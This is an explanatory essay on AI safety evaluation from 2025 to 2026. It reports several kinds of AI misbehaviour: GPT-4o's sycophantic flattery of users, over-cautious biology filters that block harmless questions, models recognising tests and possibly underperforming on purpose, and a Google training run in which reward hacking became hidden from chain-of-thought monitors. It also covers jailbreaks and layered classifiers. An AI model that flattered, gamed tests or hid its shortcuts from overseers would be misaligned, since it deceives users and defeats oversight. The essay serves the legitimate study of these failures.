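About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users extravagantly. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers.

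OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and trains it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The company combines several scores, or reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

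An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest = 0.8 − 0.3w  
flattering = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training rewards flattery over the honest answer only when w is above one third. Several small changes could each leave w below this threshold but together push it above, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

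### The tests that looked good and the testers who disagreed

OpenAI's review included offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Staff told them that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. But the test was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval, which training had already weighted too heavily.

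A small trial can also miss rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, too few to affect an average rating.

The last check was hands-on testing by experts, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI staff had identified the problem before release, and the decision to release the model was more at fault than the testing.

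On either account, OpenAI gave its quantitative results more weight than its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy was already a known risk. A researcher had described it in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had discouraged it in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI was also researching related problems, but had not made any of that research part of its release process.

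### A rollback within days

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

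The rollback probably removed only the worst of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was itself sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, however, says the restored version was from November 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

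OpenAI also took longer than those few days to detect the problem. In March, Altman and other leaders had received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how much the April update contributed, since it lasted only days and the crises continued through the spring and summer.

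### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the metrics looked good.
- It would give more weight to the judgement of people who test a model by talking to it.
- In some cases, it would add an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to try a model before launch.
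- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test for sycophancy before deployment.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI kept a promise concerns its promise to test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. According to *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, the company announced the change when it later made GPT-5 "warmer" and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

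OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomed the improvement but warned that training on the score could eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The trials with real users only partly address this worry, because a grader that misses subtle flattery would also miss it in those trials.

The new test did not cover neighbouring problems. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. It ran them on the August version of ChatGPT's default model as well, as it reported in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

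| Share of answers that met OpenAI's policy | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August figures greatly overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. But they show that a model could improve on sycophancy and still have serious faults that nobody had measured at launch. Long conversations also remained a problem, as they had been for Bing. Psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

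OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce small updates. In *Model Release Notes*, it even lists a March 2026 change that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". It rarely describes known limitations there, and it has missed some changes. On 10 January 2026, it shortened one model's reasoning time and accidentally did the same for a setting meant for longer reasoning. It disclosed this on 4 February.

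A dispute in September 2025 was less clear-cut because OpenAI had already announced that it would pass conversations showing "acute distress" to a more careful model. The Decoder reported that users then found the system also switched models on other emotional topics. Some paying subscribers complained of "silent overrides". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained the wider system only after these complaints (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

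OpenAI mentions no alpha phase in its release notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026, though it had promised one only "in some cases".

Outsiders can hardly tell whether behaviour problems now block launches, because companies seldom announce cancelled launches. A case from June 2025 suggests that OpenAI had at least become quicker to notice problems. It withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content, though the update had already reached users.

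It is equally hard to tell how much weight testers' judgement now carries against metrics. The commercial pressure behind the April decision remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

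## Biological risk in 2025: safeguards switched on before the danger was proved

Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with the faults of Bing chat and GPT-4o after users had run into them. If a developer waited for similar evidence that its model could help someone make biological weapons, that evidence might be an attack. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological misuse, though none had established that its model was dangerous enough to need them. In this approach, called precautionary activation, a developer applies the safeguards for a capability threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

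### How developers test for help with biological weapons

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. All three companies used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asks about practical problems in virology, often with images. In the strictest version, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts averaged 22.1% on this version, according to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored higher.

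Google DeepMind regards the knowledge that lets a model beat the experts as necessary, but not sufficient, for causing severe harm. A high score therefore does little to establish that a model is dangerous, although a low score is fairly reassuring.

In expert red-teaming, biosecurity specialists spend hours or days questioning the model, usually along with a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. They judge which stages of an attack the model could help with and where its mistakes would stop an attacker.

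The third method is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic gives the control group ordinary internet access, because that is the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker. The result is a ratio:

uplift = average score with the model / average score without it

Such trials were uncommon. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running a trial.

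These trials usually test written plans, which leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working in a laboratory. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how much of a barrier the lack of this skill was, or how far uplift in written plans would carry over to the real world.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing before it had the model. It had found Claude Sonnet 3.7 safe enough for its existing protections, but had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to release its next most advanced model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not the tests showed they were needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them.

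In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70 times. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

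Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
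| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four |

Deloitte's red-teamers found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted by Ho and Berg in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's policy was to act if "we're not sure if we can rule out the risk" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

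This followed from Anthropic's rules. A model needs the higher safeguards if it crosses a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold. Mixed results, such as those in the table, therefore lead to more protection.

The uplift trial's upper threshold was badly chosen, because no model could have reached it with this control group. The threshold was five times the control score, and *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105%. A reply that appears to come from Anthropic's staff conceded that the measure was "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and said the company used several others. The trial was also small, with error ranges of 12% to 38% for the control group and 50% to 76% for the group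 using the model. Pairing opposite ends of those ranges gives an uplift between 1.3 and 6.3. The result therefore could not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it was weak evidence that the model was safe.

There were two kinds of new safeguards. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that read each request and answer and block a narrow class of harmful biological information. They mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that reliably get past a model's protections on almost any question. Slower monitoring programs look for attacks that the classifiers missed, and Anthropic pays outside researchers to report others.

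Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One requires two people to authorise access. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. For example, a terabyte would take about 28 hours to leave at 10 megabytes per second.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

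On 25 February 2025, OpenAI warned in the system card for its research tool deep research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross this threshold soon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the forecast on 18 June and added that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. A company representative said that the defences would need "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

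On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI would treat the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

ChatGPT agent's test results were also mixed. It did no better than earlier models on a set of SecureBio's virology questions, on which even GPT-4o had beaten the human average. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model at repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience, but they also found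 wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model over the threshold. This reasoning corrects a weakness in its handling of GPT-2, when it justified the final release partly by comparing the full model with the version just before it.

Every conversation with ChatGPT agent passes through two filters. The first looks for anything related to biology, and the second is a reasoning model that judges whether an answer could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also trained the agent itself to refuse, had staff review suspicious accounts, and offered rewards for reports of jailbreaks. The system card gives figures for each layer:

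- On difficult prompts from expert red-teamers, the model's own training produced a safe response 87.9% of the time.
- The first filter caught 96.0% of biological content.
- The second caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a set of hard examples.

If the layers failed independently and these rates applied to the same prompts, an unsafe answer would get through on about 2.4% of the difficult prompts (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)). But attackers look for prompts that defeat every layer at once, so the figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research group, found three partial weaknesses and warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools.

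OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it tested the product with its safeguards on. The novices, who had backgrounds in other sciences, took two quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. On one topic, average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. This is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but little evidence of what the model could have done without them.

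OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote on X that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, objected that OpenAI's security standard for High models was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it.

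In August OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same precautionary grounds.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

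Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored higher than Google's earlier models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry in the card. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get past all the main obstacles. Google also asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through attack scenarios and estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. The experts judged that, compared with searching the web, it gave substantial help at some stages. These estimates and the model's general ability were the main reasons for the finding.

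Google wrote that it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level itself. Because it could not "rule out" that the model had, it launched Deep Think with extra protections. Training and filters block dangerous answers. Automated systems and human experts review use, and Google can close accounts as a result. Google's security for the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level.

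Within about ten weeks, three competitors had reached nearly the same judgement. Because they shared some tests and advisers, including SecureBio, their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than three independent findings would be.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether novices could have used these models to make a virus came later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025, while the companies were activating their safeguards. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use models without safety classifiers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.

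The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without instruction. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. The graders did not know which group each person was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, who worked without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

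This was partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the hardest tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did not do better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial was too small to reliably detect even a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected much higher rates than the trial found. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also left out steps such as obtaining materials, and gave participants just four hours of training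 in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, helped pay for the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but did not control its design.

Still, the result is evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the 2025 tests. Claude Opus 4 improved written plans by a factor of about 2.5, but the likely benefit in a real laboratory was smaller. The failed forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about Google's finding, which was based largely on experts' estimates of how much a model would help. The extra safeguards were probably unnecessary for a typical novice using mid-2025 models.

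Acting first was still reasonable in 2025, even if the danger was smaller than the companies feared. No developer could have known the trial's results in time. The researchers published them in February 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models before the trial finished. A company that waited for this kind of proof would always get results about an older model. The trial also measured average benefit, whereas OpenAI's experts worried most about a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

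### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards against biological misuse also block doctors, students and scientists, because the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons. OpenAI said it had tuned its filters to catch as much dangerous content as possible, even though this blocked some harmless use. In its hard test set, about 35% of what the second filter flagged was harmless. That share would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer. OpenAI's red-teamers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about safe biology.

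The drawback became more obvious in 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's restrictions. A biology question to Fable 5 could trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answered instead. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday questions, such as those about laboratory results or symptoms. By Anthropic's own standard, then, most of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary.

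The developers reply that a wrongly blocked question is an inconvenience that a later update can fix, while a successful biological attack could kill a great many people. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking their legitimacy and security, and OpenAI announced a similar programme for trusted users in biodefence and the life sciences. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if it later found that Opus 4 did not need them.

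This reply is convincing for the narrow filters of 2025, which targeted sustained help with weapons, but less so for broad restrictions on a whole science. The possible harm is so large that, without some estimate of its probability, the same argument could justify blocking almost anything. Exceptions also help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, and Anthropic initially offered them only to organisations it already had a relationship with. None of the companies has published an estimate of how much useful research its safeguards have prevented, so outsiders cannot properly weigh that loss against the benefits.

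### The higher threshold in 2026

By 2026 the debate had shifted to a more dangerous level of capability. Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). For CB-2, it asks whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need.

*RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the first threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a companion page, reports that it had not crossed the second. Mythos Preview tended to overcomplicate its plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

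Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the second threshold for Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted how much this judgement depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

Neither these findings nor the events of 2025 show that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, because in 2025 the companies were tracking fairly steady improvement on dangers they had already described. A warning line gives time to prepare only if a new model's improvement is smaller than the distance between the warning and the danger. In Anthropic's uplift trials, the score rose from 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, a gain of 1.0 in one generation. The company's two lines, 2.8 and 5, were 2.2 apart, so a gain of more than 2.2 could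 have taken a model from below the first line to above the second in a single release.

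## Tests that stopped giving clear answers

In 2025, mixed results in biology left developers unsure whether their models had reached a threshold. Over the next year they became unsure about other dangers too, because several kinds of test stopped measuring what they were built to measure. Models passed some tests so easily that the results could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, and they recognised others as tests. In one training run at Google, a model's written reasoning looked increasingly innocent while its behaviour got worse.

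### When a pass means very little

Many safety tests, like the virology questions of 2025, are informative mainly when a model fails them. Anthropic calls these rule-out tests. They are saturated when nearly every new model passes.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a fail lowers the estimated chance of danger to about 0.1%. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 10.4%, so the developer has learned almost nothing and still has to address a risk of about 10%.

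Anthropic was close to this position when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On this point, its *System Card* (2026) for the model focuses mostly on a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. The automated tests consisted of research and programming tasks, and several had pass marks based on what a human expert could do in a given number of hours.

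| Task | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 300 times faster | 427 times |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | Up to 21.99 |
| Difficult software repairs | 50% | 47% |
| Hardest part of writing a compiler | 90% | 66% |

The model fell short of the last two thresholds, but Anthropic considered most of the tests saturated and expected to drop them. It passed the first threshold only with an experimental scaffold, which more than doubled its usual score. With the standard scaffold it would have scored below 214, well under the threshold, so passing depended on how hard the testers tried.

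Other tests had similar problems. In biology, the automated tests for the higher threshold, CBRN-4, were largely saturated, and Anthropic admitted that it had limited understanding of the attackers this threshold concerns, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Opus 4.6 also solved about 100% of a standard set of hacking problems when it had 30 tries at each, and it showed signs of hacking abilities that Anthropic had expected to appear later. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, and now it had no test that could track further progress. Two months later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of that model's hacking skill.

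### A survey of sixteen employees

Because the automated tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's judgement. It had surveyed employees about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

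Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for asking people. A researcher's job is more than a series of short tasks, and the company's staff had seen weaknesses that short tests miss. With some help, Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day, but it struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic also pointed out that expert judgement already plays a large part in assessing biological risk.

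Anthropic also guarded against being wrong about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that Anthropic had controlled the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage risks to that standard anyway, so that it would not have to depend on a subjective judgement about the threshold. It had taken much the same approach with the precautionary activation of 2025.

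Critics thought the process was breaking down. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, called the decision "crazy" and contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, which he thought would probably have required a pause in development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, called it "objectively nuts", though he had some sympathy for the company because neither it nor its competitors faced much pressure to do better. The critics' underlying complaint was that a threshold is supposed to settle the matter in advance. A threshold does little to constrain a developer that can replace its tests with a staff survey once a model passes them.

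The most detailed criticism came in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have produced the same unanimous result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is far too high to rule anything out. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no cuts.

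The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who had given worrying answers could push the result in the same direction, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen out of sixteen.

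METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So Anthropic was probably right about this model, but much of the evidence for that came after the release.

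METR also objected more broadly that ruling out full automation of AI research does not rule out a model that greatly speeds it up. For example, a model could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Once models saturate the tests, a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is about as reliable as the judgement of the people who made the finding. Anthropic's employees had plenty of experience with its models, but their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

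Anthropic changed its procedure the same month. Under the third version of its safety framework, it still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts less weight on individual rule-out tests and publishes regular reports on the overall risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the new rules, acknowledges that the remaining evidence is flawed, since performance trends are noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports are subjective and may be unreliable. The new threshold for automated research is whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

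The tests also depend increasingly on the models being tested. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could have interfered with this work. Anthropic thought the risk was insignificant, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. That reasoning is a little circular if the evidence comes from tests that the model helped to run.

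### Models that recognise a test

In March 2024, Anthropic employee Alex Albert described an odd answer from Claude 3 Opus. Testers had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents on other subjects to see whether the model could find it. The model found it and added that the sentence was so out of place that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test its attention. Albert took this as a sign that the field needed more realistic tests.

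Evaluation awareness had little effect on the results of a memory test, because a model that suspects a test still has to find the sentence. It matters more in tests of behaviour, where a model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, and then act differently in ordinary use.

By 2025 Anthropic was counting such remarks. It had another model act as an automated auditor and put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the reported figure was about 29%, but this was an estimate of awareness from the model's internal activity, and it included cases where the model wrote nothing about a test. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

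Evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 had already shown that counting a model's remarks about being tested was not enough. Opus 4.6 made such remarks less often than Opus 4.5, but the UK AI Security Institute found it better at recognising a test when asked, so a developer that counted only the remarks would have wrongly seen an improvement.

Researchers can try to measure the effect of this awareness by suppressing it. They look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, reduce that pattern while the model works, and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse. That suggests ordinary tests made it look somewhat safer than it was. But the model might also use the same suspicion to recognise misuse in real conversations, in which case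 suppressing it removes a safeguard. The method was also imperfect because it reduced the model's remarks about being tested more clearly than it reduced the underlying awareness.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much awareness could distort a result. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it does so in a random share r of cases, then

observed rate of bad behaviour = true rate × (1 − r)

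With r at 29%, ten bad actions in 1,000 test transcripts would correspond to about 14 in 1,000 ordinary ones, which is a fairly small correction. But the suspicion is probably concentrated in the most dramatic scenarios, which look most like tests and are also where developers look for the worst behaviour. If a model recognises all of those scenarios as tests, a clean result on them is almost no evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

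People in the field disagree about how serious this is. Opus 4.6's output mentioned testing so often that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did not reach a formal assessment in the time it had. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that it was becoming harder to distinguish a well-behaved model from one "merely responding to the test". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind was less worried. He thought models were probably responding to wording and components that many tests share. If he is right, better-designed tests should help, but only until models learn to recognise the new tests too.

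Developers have started to make tests more like ordinary use. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied the model's behaviour in pilot use by its own staff and consenting outside users. For Mythos Preview, it ran a test of destructive behaviour that generated new continuations of existing transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Such a test contains fewer clues that it is a test than an invented scenario does. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during training for signs of reasoning about how its work would be graded.

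A model that knows it is being tested could also deliberately do badly to appear less dangerous. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for signs of this, and researchers read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, but the company acknowledged that such a check could easily miss subtle underperformance. Google now considers both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance when it assesses biological and chemical risk, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

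### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A developer can also read a model's chain of thought. This is especially useful for detecting reward hacking, because models often write that they plan to take a shortcut. But the reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to leave such plans out.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which the company accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a high score, training favours using it without mentioning it.

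Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often words connected with reward hacking appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage of Google's report quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. If that 26% is roughly the increase in actual shortcuts, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

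| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking about 26% more shortcuts, but anyone relying on its reasoning would have counted about 10% fewer. Searching only for suspicious words would have shown an even larger apparent drop.

The run was small and wasn't used in any model Google released, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models. But in a similar run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the first run.

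Dragan and Popa cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy protects the evidence only if developers also prevent mistakes in the training software. Six months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that oversights it found late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview had put it at risk of overestimating how reliable the monitoring of written reasoning was.

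Incriminating reasoning is still strong evidence of a problem, because a model has little reason to invent a plan to cheat, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well. A developer needs to know how the model was trained before giving such reasoning much weight. The developer also needs to check the finished work, which is how Google could tell that shortcuts were increasing.

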